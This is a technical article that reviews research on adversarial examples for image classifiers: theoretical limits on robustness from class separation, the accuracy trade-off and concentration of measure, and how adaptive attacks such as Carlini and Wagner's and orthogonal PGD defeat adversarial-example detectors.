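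Detectors tested against adaptive attacks fall well short of the theoretical limit. The best CIFAR-10 defence of Chen and colleagues had a robust accuracy with detection of 57% at 8/255 and 22% at 16/255. By the converse, the current RobustBench leader could in principle yield a detector with about 74% at 16/255. But Chen and colleagues started from a weaker network and let their detector reject at most 5% of correctly classified unmodified images, while the ideal detector would reject about a fifth of them.

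## The case that extra distance has limits and costs

A detector can at most double the distance that some classifier could already withstand, so its potential depends largely on how far training can increase that distance. The increase is limited because the decision boundary has to pass somewhere between originals of different classes. Problems may appear well before that limit, since moving the boundary away from some originals can move it into others. These arguments all rest on assumptions about the data that real images may not meet.

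### The gap between classes

Suppose two originals with different labels are a distance D apart. The point halfway between them is D/2 from both, and any label a classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. So no classifier can correctly label every perturbation of size D/2 for both originals.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call data *r-separated* if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the closest member then labels every example correctly under any perturbation smaller than r. The perturbed example is still less than r from its original position, which belongs to the correct class, and more than r from every member of the other classes.

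They measured the ℓ∞ separation of four image sets. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with only some of its classes.

| Dataset | ε in their tests | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

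The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 images. Two are copies of the same image with different labels, and the third is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also had a few duplicates and noisy images.

Half the smallest distance between training images of different classes exceeds the tested ε on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 it is about 27/255, more than three times the usual ε of 8/255. But Chen and colleagues tested rejection at larger budgets. Their 0.4 on MNIST and roughly 0.06 on SVHN are both more than half the smallest distance, so no classifier without a detector could protect every training image at those budgets. This affects only the closest pairs, and most images are further from other classes.

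Adding images to a dataset can lower its smallest distance but never raise it, so the separation of all possible images may be smaller than these figures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that very close pairs must be rare if none appear between the training and test sets.

A harder problem is that their classifier requires a complete set of the possible members of each class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a new image of a dog may be closer to some training image of a cat. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't mean one can be learned. It constructs a family of problems that all have a perfectly robust classifier, and where a learner can reach 100% ordinary accuracy using only the sign of one feature. The other d − 1 features lie at the corners of a hypercube,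 and any function can link them to the label. There are 2^(d−1) corners, and examples at some of them give no information about the labels at the rest.

### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which making a classifier robust necessarily lowers its accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has one reliable feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

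With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.8% of the time. With p = 0.95, the reliable feature is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the weak features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, or 2η, can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. The average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.03y, so a classifier that relies on that average is almost always wrong. Overwriting the reliable feature would take a budget of at least 1.

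The problem affects every accurate classifier, however it combines the features. Consider one that is 99% accurate:

1. The reliable feature disagrees with the label on 5% of inputs. The classifier makes errors on 1% of inputs in total, so even if all its errors fall in this group, it gets at most a fifth of the group wrong. On the other four fifths it sides with the weak features.
2. The attacker now takes an input whose reliable feature is correct and shifts the weak features by 2η. The result looks exactly like an input of the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong.
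3. The classifier sides with the weak features on at least four fifths of such inputs, and this time they are misleading. It gets at most a fifth of them right.
4. These inputs make up 95% of the total, so robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

A classifier with error rate δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the reliable feature has 95% standard and robust accuracy. More training data doesn't remove the limit, which applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

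Yang and colleagues reply that this problem is not r-separated. Inputs of different classes can be arbitrarily close, because random noise makes the classes overlap and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong. The bound also applies only when ε is at least 2η, the distance between a weak feature's average values in the two classes. In the image sets they measured, the classes are much further apart than the tested ε, so a trade-off is not inevitable there.

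This answers the claim that the trade-off is inevitable for images, but it doesn't explain why training produces one. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated part of the reply, arguing that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may reach their accuracy through brittle features that robust training removes.

Yang and colleagues instead blame poor generalisation to new images. Under a short PGD attack, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but 43.5% on test images. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the ordinary accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.8% to 93.5% and its robust accuracy from 58.1% to 63.2%. Dropout also helped TRADES on CIFAR-10, but with standard adversarial training on that dataset it raised ordinary accuracy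 and slightly lowered robust accuracy.

Later progress mostly supports Yang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the 2018 network from Madry and colleagues was 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unmodified images than the undefended network. The current RobustBench leader is only 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended network, and it is far more robust than the 2018 network. The true loss of accuracy is probably more than 1.1 points, because an ordinarily trained network with the leader's size and extra data would likely be more accurate than the undefended network.

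### Errors close to almost every input

The separation argument allows for a classifier that never makes errors. Real classifiers do make them, and in high dimensions even a small error region can be close to almost every input. Mathematicians call this effect *concentration of measure*.

Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation 1 in each of n independent dimensions. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of n squares that each average 1, so nearly all inputs lie about √n from the centre. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, which gives a distance of about 55.

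Suppose the classifier errs whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. A typical input has a first coordinate near 0, so an attacker has to raise it by about 2.33, or 4% of the input's distance from the centre, and by less than that for half of all inputs.

A differently shaped error region would not help the defender. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that among all regions with the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) has the fewest inputs within any given distance of it. So for any classifier with an error rate μ below one half, the median distance to the nearest error is at most −Φ⁻¹(μ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. This bound is 2.33 for an error rate of 1% and 4.75 for one in a million, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles it.

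Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested a similar case with trained networks. Their two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

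"Adversarial Spheres" studies classifiers that separate two concentric spheres in n dimensions. It proves that, for a fixed error rate, the largest possible average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Sixty networks of three designs came close to this limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure. The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and one network with a design suited to the problem made none when it had unlimited training data. With a million training points, the same design learned the wrong value for most of its 500 coefficients, yet its errors were too rare for random testing to find.

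The sphere result is also a problem for detectors. The attack moved only along the inner sphere, so every adversarial point it found was a legitimate member of the class and came from the same distribution as legitimate inputs. This contradicts the argument by Grosse and colleagues that adversarial points must come from a different distribution. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that no identifying characteristic could reveal the points the attack found.

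### Whether images behave like a Gaussian

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument to inputs whose values lie between 0 and 1, as pixels do. Their theorem covers any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible inputs. The share of the class that the classifier either mislabels or leaves with an adversarial point within ℓ2 distance ε is at least

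1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the class's highest probability density, which is 1 when the class's images are spread evenly over all possible inputs. If U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is at least 99.97%, even though two CIFAR-10-sized inputs can be up to 55 apart.

Real images are far from evenly spread across the possible inputs. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and most possible inputs look like static. If a class were confined to half the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values, U would be 2^3072, and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 18, compared with a usual test budget of 0.5. Real classes are probably far more concentrated than this, so we can conclude little from the theorem about small perturbations of real images.

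Shafahi and colleagues also show that the limit on robustness doesn't depend on the number of pixels alone. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels gives the image four times as many dimensions. This doubles the ℓ2 limit on robustness, but it also doubles the ℓ2 length of every image. Networks trained on these enlarged digits were much more robust than networks trained on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 images have slightly fewer dimensions. The researchers suggest that the limit is lower for CIFAR-10 because its images are more varied.

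Measurements on MNIST suggest that ordinary networks are still well short of the limit. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the images and was at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the images in the dataset. An ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Concentration therefore allowed a distance about five times larger than the network achieved.

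Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) made a similar calculation for CIFAR-10 in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searching for a half-space that contained a fixed share of the images but had as few images as possible within 8/255 of it. A classifier that erred only in that half-space would have more than 93% robust accuracy. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had estimated about 82% using a less efficient search. The best network in the RobustBench ranking reaches 73.71%, so concentration cannot explain most of its errors at that distance.

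However, nobody has built a classifier whose errors form such a region. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the calculation ignores the images' labels, so the region may not resemble the mistakes classifiers make. A realistic ceiling could be below 93%. That figure also applies only to ε = 8/255, and the ceiling falls as ε grows.

The Gaussian argument does apply exactly to one kind of input, an image with random Gaussian noise added. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, which moves a CIFAR-10-sized image about 5.54 in ℓ2 distance. If a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy versions, the nearest misclassified point is only 0.23 from the original image.

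Most test images came close to this linear prediction on the networks measured. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it the most, and its errors were further away than predicted. The prediction could also be far off for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246. A targeted attack found an error at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found one at 0.024.

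On all five networks tested, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error was already close to the theoretical maximum. A defender can push errors much further from noisy images only by mislabelling fewer of them, and Ford and colleagues attribute most of adversarial training's benefit on such images to this reduction in mislabelling. The theorem that sets the maximum does not limit how far errors can be from the clean original.

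### Networks before training

Adversarial points may be close to the original input for a reason unrelated to the data. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study untrained convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with random weights. The sign of the network's single output is the label. They prove that, for a typical input x with d values, one gradient step of length proportional to ‖x‖/√d changes the label with probability at least 95%.

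The proof sketch uses three facts that hold with high probability for a random network. The output at x is no larger than some constant a, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C of x. If an attacker follows the gradient downhill for that distance, the slope stays at 2C/3 or steeper. The output therefore falls by at least (2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than enough to change its sign.

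For a CIFAR-10-sized input, 1/√d is about 1.8%. DeepFool's average perturbation on a trained CIFAR-10 network was similar, at 2.3% of the image's length, but the theorem leaves out a constant factor, so the match may be a coincidence. "Most" in the paper's title means most random choices of weights. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen much, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The earlier *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) did not restrict width, but it proved only that adversarial examples exist within a larger distance.

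The result implies that closeness is the starting condition, which training has to overcome. It sets no limit on trained networks.

### More margin than necessary

Training can also move the decision boundary too far. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that adversarial training increases the margin more than necessary along some adversarial directions, and they attribute part of the lost accuracy to this excess.

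Suppose an original of class A is at 0 on a line, originals of class B start at 3, and the training budget is 1. A boundary anywhere between 1 and 2 protects both classes. If training pushes the boundary to 3.5, the class A original is further from it than the budget requires, but the classifier mislabels every class B original between 3 and 3.5.

Their remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds training examples called helpers, which lie further out in the adversarial direction and carry a different class's label. In the example, a helper at 2 with label B would keep the boundary below 2. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes HAT as TRADES with an extra term for helpers.

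Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in accuracy over existing defences without a loss of robustness. The results published with their code, *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2022), include these CIFAR-10 networks of similar size:

| Training | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy on unmodified images | Robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 8/255 | 84.90% | 49.08% |
| HAT | 12/255 | 79.30% | 33.47% |
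| HAT with extra data | 8/255 | 86.86% | 57.09% |

Even with the remedy, raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 12/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Extra data improved both measures, which again suggests that the trade-off at 8/255 comes partly from limited training data.

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a larger training budget gives more examples an excessive margin, especially those near the boundary. The perturbed versions of these examples cross into areas occupied by natural examples of other classes, which is a drawback of giving every original the same budget. The paper suggests only that excessive margin might explain the lost accuracy.

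Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy also depends on the network. TRADES has a setting that controls how strongly it penalizes changes in the output near each training image. On MNIST, raising that setting from 1 to 6 made a small network's output change much more slowly, but ordinary accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.5% and robust accuracy at 0.1 fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. In a larger network, the same change left ordinary accuracy at 99.6% and raised robust accuracy from 98.1% to 98.7%. The small network may have lacked the capacity for a boundary that was both smooth and accurate.

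Researchers are still trying to reduce the trade-off, for example in *Robust Alignment* (2026).

### Measuring the boundary itself

A minimum-norm attack measures the distance to the boundary in one direction. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked in many directions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. After finding a nearby adversarial point, they repeatedly searched for the next closest one whose perturbation was at a right angle to all the earlier ones, for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary in random directions between those directions.

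Adding directions increased the distance slowly and smoothly, with most of the increase coming from the first few. Adversarial points are therefore not isolated pockets or narrow spikes in the boundary. This helps explain why pushing them outward is difficult, since removing the closest one leaves many others almost as close.

Adversarial training moved the boundary outward, flattened it, and made the distance to it vary less between directions. The perturbations needed to fool the robust network became visible to people by about the 20th direction, compared with beyond the 50th for the ordinary network. Random directions count only where the boundary lies within the valid pixel range.

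A classifier can have a flatter boundary without being less accurate. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimated the size of the boundary by sampling random points and using the fast gradient sign method to check which lay very close to it. A more convoluted boundary has more points near it. Among convolutional networks with different amounts of dropout, those with smaller boundaries were more accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. The pattern was less consistent in fully connected networks, which are less suited to images. Dropout also changes networks in other ways, so the smaller boundaries may not have caused the higher accuracy.

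## How much further detectors have made attackers go

An adaptive attacker facing a detector needs a point that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. Researchers can estimate how much further from the original this point has to be by running the same minimum-norm attack with and without the detector. However, a large increase may only mean that the attack was bad at finding closer points that pass the detector.

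### An extra class for adversarial points

Grosse and colleagues, who measured how far attacks shift the statistics of a set of images, also built a detector for single inputs. They trained it in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and attack it on its own training data.
2. Give all the resulting adversarial points the same new label, "outlier", whichever attack produced them.
3. Train a second classifier on batches that are two-thirds legitimate inputs and one-third adversarial points.

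On MNIST, the second classifier labelled as outliers 99.9% of points made with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3 and 84% of points made with the saliency-map attack. It wrongly flagged about 0.5% of legitimate digits. A classifier trained only on fast-gradient points missed 90% of saliency-map points, although training on saliency-map points did help detect fast-gradient ones.

According to the paper's abstract, the method either detects more than 80% of adversarial points or raises the necessary perturbation by more than 150%. The second figure comes from Android malware, not images. Each app was a list of 955 yes-or-no features, and the saliency-map attack initially had to change an average of 2.3 of them. Adding the outlier class raised that average to as much as 5.8, an increase of about 150%, or three or four more features out of 955. The attack still succeeded as often as before.

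Grosse and colleagues then tried a less efficient version of the same attack, which needed 6.6 changes against the original classifier. It failed completely against the outlier class, even with 90 changes allowed, so the measured benefit depended heavily on how good the attack was.

### One objective for classifier and detector

Carlini and Wagner tested the outlier class and nine other detectors with their own minimum-norm attack. On MNIST, the outlier class caught 98.5% of adversarial points when the attacker was unaware of it. They then attacked the classifier with the outlier class directly, which needed no new method because "outlier" is one more class whose logit the target class has to exceed. The attack succeeded on every image, and the mean ℓ2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

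A detector that is a separate network takes more work. Gong and colleagues had trained one that outputs a number D, positive for suspect images and negative for legitimate ones. Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier by adding a class with the logit

(D(x′) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x′)ⱼ,

where the maximum is the classifier's highest logit. If that logit is 10 and D is 0.5, the added class has a logit of 15 and wins, so the merged network flags the image. If D is −0.2, the added logit is 8 and the classifier's label stands. The attacker then minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′) as before, with f computed on the merged network. The penalty f stays positive until the target class beats both the other classes and the detector's class. Multiplying by the classifier's logit keeps the two parts on a similar scale, so a single constant c can work for both.

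Kernel density estimation, a detector by Feinman and colleagues, needed a separate penalty. It measures how close an image's features in the network's last hidden layer lie to those of training images from the predicted class, and flags images with a low density. The attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (f(x′) + h(x′)), where h(x′) = max(−log density(x′) − τ, 0).

The term h is zero once the density reaches the level set by τ. Carlini and Wagner first found an ordinary adversarial point, then adjusted it until it also passed the detector. Working in two stages let them use a different c for each.

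The table shows the mean ℓ2 distances for five detectors. Dropout uncertainty, also by Feinman and colleagues, runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flags images whose predictions vary.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
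| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Network on internal features (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped substantially only on simple datasets. The kernel density figure is probably higher than a practical detector would achieve. Carlini and Wagner set the threshold τ at the median for the training images, so an adversarial point had to look more typical than half of them to pass. Pang and colleagues later used the same strict rule for their own detector.

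Hiding the detector's parameters didn't help much either. When the attacker had only a substitute trained on different images, the attack on the outlier class still succeeded 98% of the time. The mean distance was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an undefended classifier.

### Large percentages of small distances

Metzen and colleagues' detector raised the distance by 34% on CIFAR-10, from 0.169 to 0.227, while the outlier class raised it by only 10% on MNIST. In absolute terms, though, the detector's increase is much smaller. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, it is about a quarter of one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale, compared with nearly two steps per pixel for the outlier class.

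The same applies to the largest relative gain in the table, the rise to 1.1 on CIFAR-10 against dropout uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner call this a factor of five, and describe dropout uncertainty as the only one of the ten detectors they did not completely break. But a distance of 1.1 is about five steps per number, and they found the changes still imperceptible. On MNIST, a distance of 3.81 is about 35 steps per pixel, which people could start to notice.

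A relative gain also depends on the classifier chosen as the baseline. Bhagoji and colleagues reduced each MNIST image to its principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most, before classifying it. With 25 components, adversarial points were nearly three times further from the original images than with all 784. But this comparison used a simple fully connected network, and an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was both more accurate and harder to attack.

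Some detectors worked on MNIST because ordinary attacks make the border pixels slightly positive. These pixels are almost always zero in legitimate images, where the digit is centered. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector picked up this difference through the principal components that contribute little to legitimate digits. An attacker can evade this detector by leaving those components unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such empty border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference.

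Kernel density also lost its advantage on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial points had a higher density than their originals, so even an attacker unaware of the detector would usually evade it. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, an approach that earlier work had found effective on MNIST.

Dropout uncertainty showed the opposite pattern, increasing the attacker's distance by a larger proportion on CIFAR-10. The attacker doesn't know which parts of the network the defender will switch off, so the adversarial point has to fool many versions of the network. Even without this defense, points that transfer between networks on CIFAR-10 need roughly four times the usual distance.

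### How the loss decided the outcome

Carlini and Wagner first attacked dropout uncertainty with the same merged network they used against Gong and colleagues' detector, but the defence still caught 60% of the adversarial points. The attack failed because the uncertainty score comes from the classifier's probabilities, so no single constant c worked throughout the search, as with cross-entropy in their original attack.

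They then dropped the uncertainty score from the objective, sampled several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and added up the ordinary attack loss for all of them. If every version gives the target label, the predictions agree and the uncertainty is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, whereas the first attempt alone would have made the detector look fairly strong.

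Li and Li proposed blurring each image before classification by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. This removed 80% of low-confidence adversarial points, those only just past the decision boundary. An attacker who didn't account for the blur could still succeed by aiming further past the boundary, but had to triple the distance from the original image.

However, averaging is a weighted sum, so blurring is the same as adding a layer at the start of the network. The mean distance increased threefold only when the attack left out this layer. When Carlini and Wagner included it in the network they attacked, the mean distance did not increase.

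### Avoiding wasted perturbation

Minimizing the sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's can also lead an attack to favor a point that fools only one of them. Suppose an attack succeeds only when both losses are below zero. Losses of 1 and −4 add up to −3, while losses of −0.5 and −0.5 add up to −1. The first total is lower, but only the second pair is a successful attack. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this *perturbation waste*, because the attacker has used part of the perturbation budget on a goal already met. Weighting one of the losses differently could correct this, but the attacker doesn't know the right weight in advance, and it may change during the search.

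Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) had already encountered a similar problem in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*. Their attack on a merged network often got stuck at points that the detector still flagged. They got better results by attacking the classifier until it made an error, and only then attacking the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues' *selective* attack follows the same rule, returning to the classifier whenever the label becomes correct again.

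Switching can undo earlier progress if a step toward one goal moves the point away from the other. The *orthogonal* attack therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. Suppose the best direction for fooling the classifier is (1, 0), and the best direction for evading the detector is (−0.6, 0.8). A step along (1, 0) would move the point 0.6 in the wrong direction for the detector. Removing that part leaves (0.64, 0.48), which is at a right angle to the detector's direction and so, to a first approximation, leaves the detector's score unchanged. The step still makes 64% of the original progress against the classifier.

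They ran both attacks on three CIFAR-10 detectors, and the orthogonal attack on a fourth that works on ImageNet:

- The honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the classifier that attacks tend to exploit, then looks for the resulting pattern in its internal activity.
- Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's internal activity.
- The sensitivity detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second network whose decision boundary differs.
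- The steganalysis detector looks for disturbed relationships between neighbouring pixels, a technique for finding hidden messages in images.

The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded, using whichever of the two attacks did better. ε is an ℓ∞ budget.

| Detector | Success in the designers' own tests, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 50% false positives |
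|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

When one of these fixed-budget attacks succeeds, the minimal distance is at most the budget. At a 5% false positive rate, each attack found a point within 0.031 (about 8/255) of the original that received the chosen wrong label and passed the detector. Even a detector set to reject half of all legitimate images would have stopped fewer than half of the attacks. The steganalysis result is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a different final classifier.

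Removing the conflicting part of each step, as the orthogonal attack does, did not always help. Against dense-layer analysis at ε = 0.01, the orthogonal attack succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 83% for the selective attack. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly to new defences.

Some earlier evidence for detectors came from attacks with joint objectives, which may have used larger perturbations than necessary. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) combined a density detector with a different training loss for the classifier, and reported that an attacker with full knowledge needed much larger perturbations, with visible noise.

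*When Not to Classify* (Miller and colleagues, 2017) seems to support more directly the case for pushing points outward. An attack on its classifier and detector together succeeded most often, 25% of the time, at an ℓ2 distance of about 2.9. At larger distances, the detector caught more of the points. But an attacker with a larger budget can still use the closer points, so a good search within the budget cannot do worse as the budget grows. Different images may also have been vulnerable at different distances, in which case choosing the best distance for each image would succeed on more than 25% of them. Tramèr found the paper's result implausible for a separate reason, the robust classifier it implies.

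Yin and colleagues reported that attackers had to move images further to evade their detectors than to evade dropout uncertainty. They trained one detector for each class, using legitimate images of that class and images of other classes perturbed to fool the detector. The mean ℓ2 distance was 5.65 on MNIST, compared with 3.68 for dropout uncertainty, and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.1. The comparison is rough, because their threshold rejected 5% of legitimate images, while the dropout detector flagged fewer than 1% on MNIST.

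### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

The main response to adaptive attackers is still to train the detector on attacks that target the detector itself. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this training as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector to lower it.

Other recent detectors have had less demanding tests. *FeatureLens* (2025) summarises each image in 51 numbers describing its frequencies, edges and textures, and gives them to a small classifier. It tests the detector against the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's original attack and a ready-made collection of adversarial images. None of these was designed to evade the detector, so the results apply only to attackers who are unaware of it.

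*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) describes a detector that compares an image with many text descriptions and looks for an unusual pattern of matches. Most of its tests use attacks on the underlying model alone, but some use attacks aimed at the detector. *GraphRectify*, from the same month, transfers a detector from one network to another, and its tests also include attacks on the classifier and detector together.

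Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran the most informative recent test, published in November in *Learning to Verify*. They leave an ordinary classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the *verifier*, to correctly label adversarial points that fool the classifier and are hard for the verifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier's probability for the classifier's label falls below a threshold, which rejects about 5% of legitimate images.

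They attacked this system and four older detection scores, each with an attack aimed at it. Each figure is the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also passed the detector, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Classifier's confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
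| Energy, computed from all the logits | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance from typical internal features | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Small classifier on internal features | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

Nearly all the benefit came from training against adaptive attacks, which cut the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that passed the verifier from 99.8% to 53.8% in matching runs. The paper's other idea was to make the training attacks imitate the internal activity typical of the target class. This improved the verifier's accuracy on unmodified images but made it easier to evade.

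The fourth row is relevant to newer detectors based on feature distances. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates typical features in a way that a few corrupted samples cannot distort. An attacker can still search for an image whose features look typical.

The verifier protects some images, but its gain is modest compared with that of a robust classifier. Almost every attack fooled the unprotected classifier and 57% of attacks passed the verifier, so the system protected at most about 45% of CIFAR-10 images. Pang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18, the same standard design, and it classified 48.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack at the same budget without rejecting any. The verifier does better on unmodified images, where the classifier keeps its 93% accuracy before rejections. Standard adversarial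 training lowered this accuracy to about 83% in Pang and colleagues' tests.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried ℓ2 attacks of size up to 3. These passed the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. They present this as a weakness against other types of perturbation, but size probably matters too. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, so a limit of 3 lets the attacker go considerably further. STL-10 images are normally 96 × 96 pixels, and the same change gives an ℓ2 size of about 5.2, so a limit of 3 is more restrictive there. If this explanation is right, the adaptive attacker used the extra distance to evade the detector, and larger perturbations became harder to catch.

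Another kind of detector records earlier submissions and looks for the series of similar images that an attacker without access to the network has to send. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that OARS, an adaptive attack on such detectors, still succeeded against its method, but only by adding substantial noise. It argues that any other adaptive attack would need similarly large perturbations, but a result for one attack can't establish that. An attacker who has a copy of the network can also search privately and submit only the final image, which leaves no series to detect.

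## Whether one detector can catch points near the boundary and points far past it

A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary. Legitimate inputs usually lie further from the boundary, so a detector with access to the classifier can look for inputs that are unusually close to it. The attacker can respond by pushing the adversarial point further past the boundary, but this requires a larger perturbation. To stop both kinds of attack, the detector would have to reject points that are too far past the boundary as well as points that are too close to it.

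### Shaking the input

A detector can test whether an input is close to the boundary by adding random noise to it many times and counting how often the label changes. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every feature. If the boundary is flat, only the noise component perpendicular to it affects the label, and that component also has standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of features.

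The table applies this to the linear example, where the original is at (3, 4) and the boundary is 4 away. The noise has σ = 0.5.

| Adversarial point | Distance from the original | Depth | Noisy copies that return to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 4.5 | σ | 16% |
| (0, 0) | 5 | 2σ | 2.3% |

The original is 8σ from the boundary, so noise practically never changes its label. If a detector flags inputs whose label changes in more than a few percent of the noisy copies, the attacker has to go about 2σ past the boundary. This extra distance is the same however far the original is from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, an original at distance 40 would need a perturbation of about 41. The defender can force a larger perturbation by using more noise, but this also flags more legitimate inputs, because those within about 2σ of the boundary fail the test.

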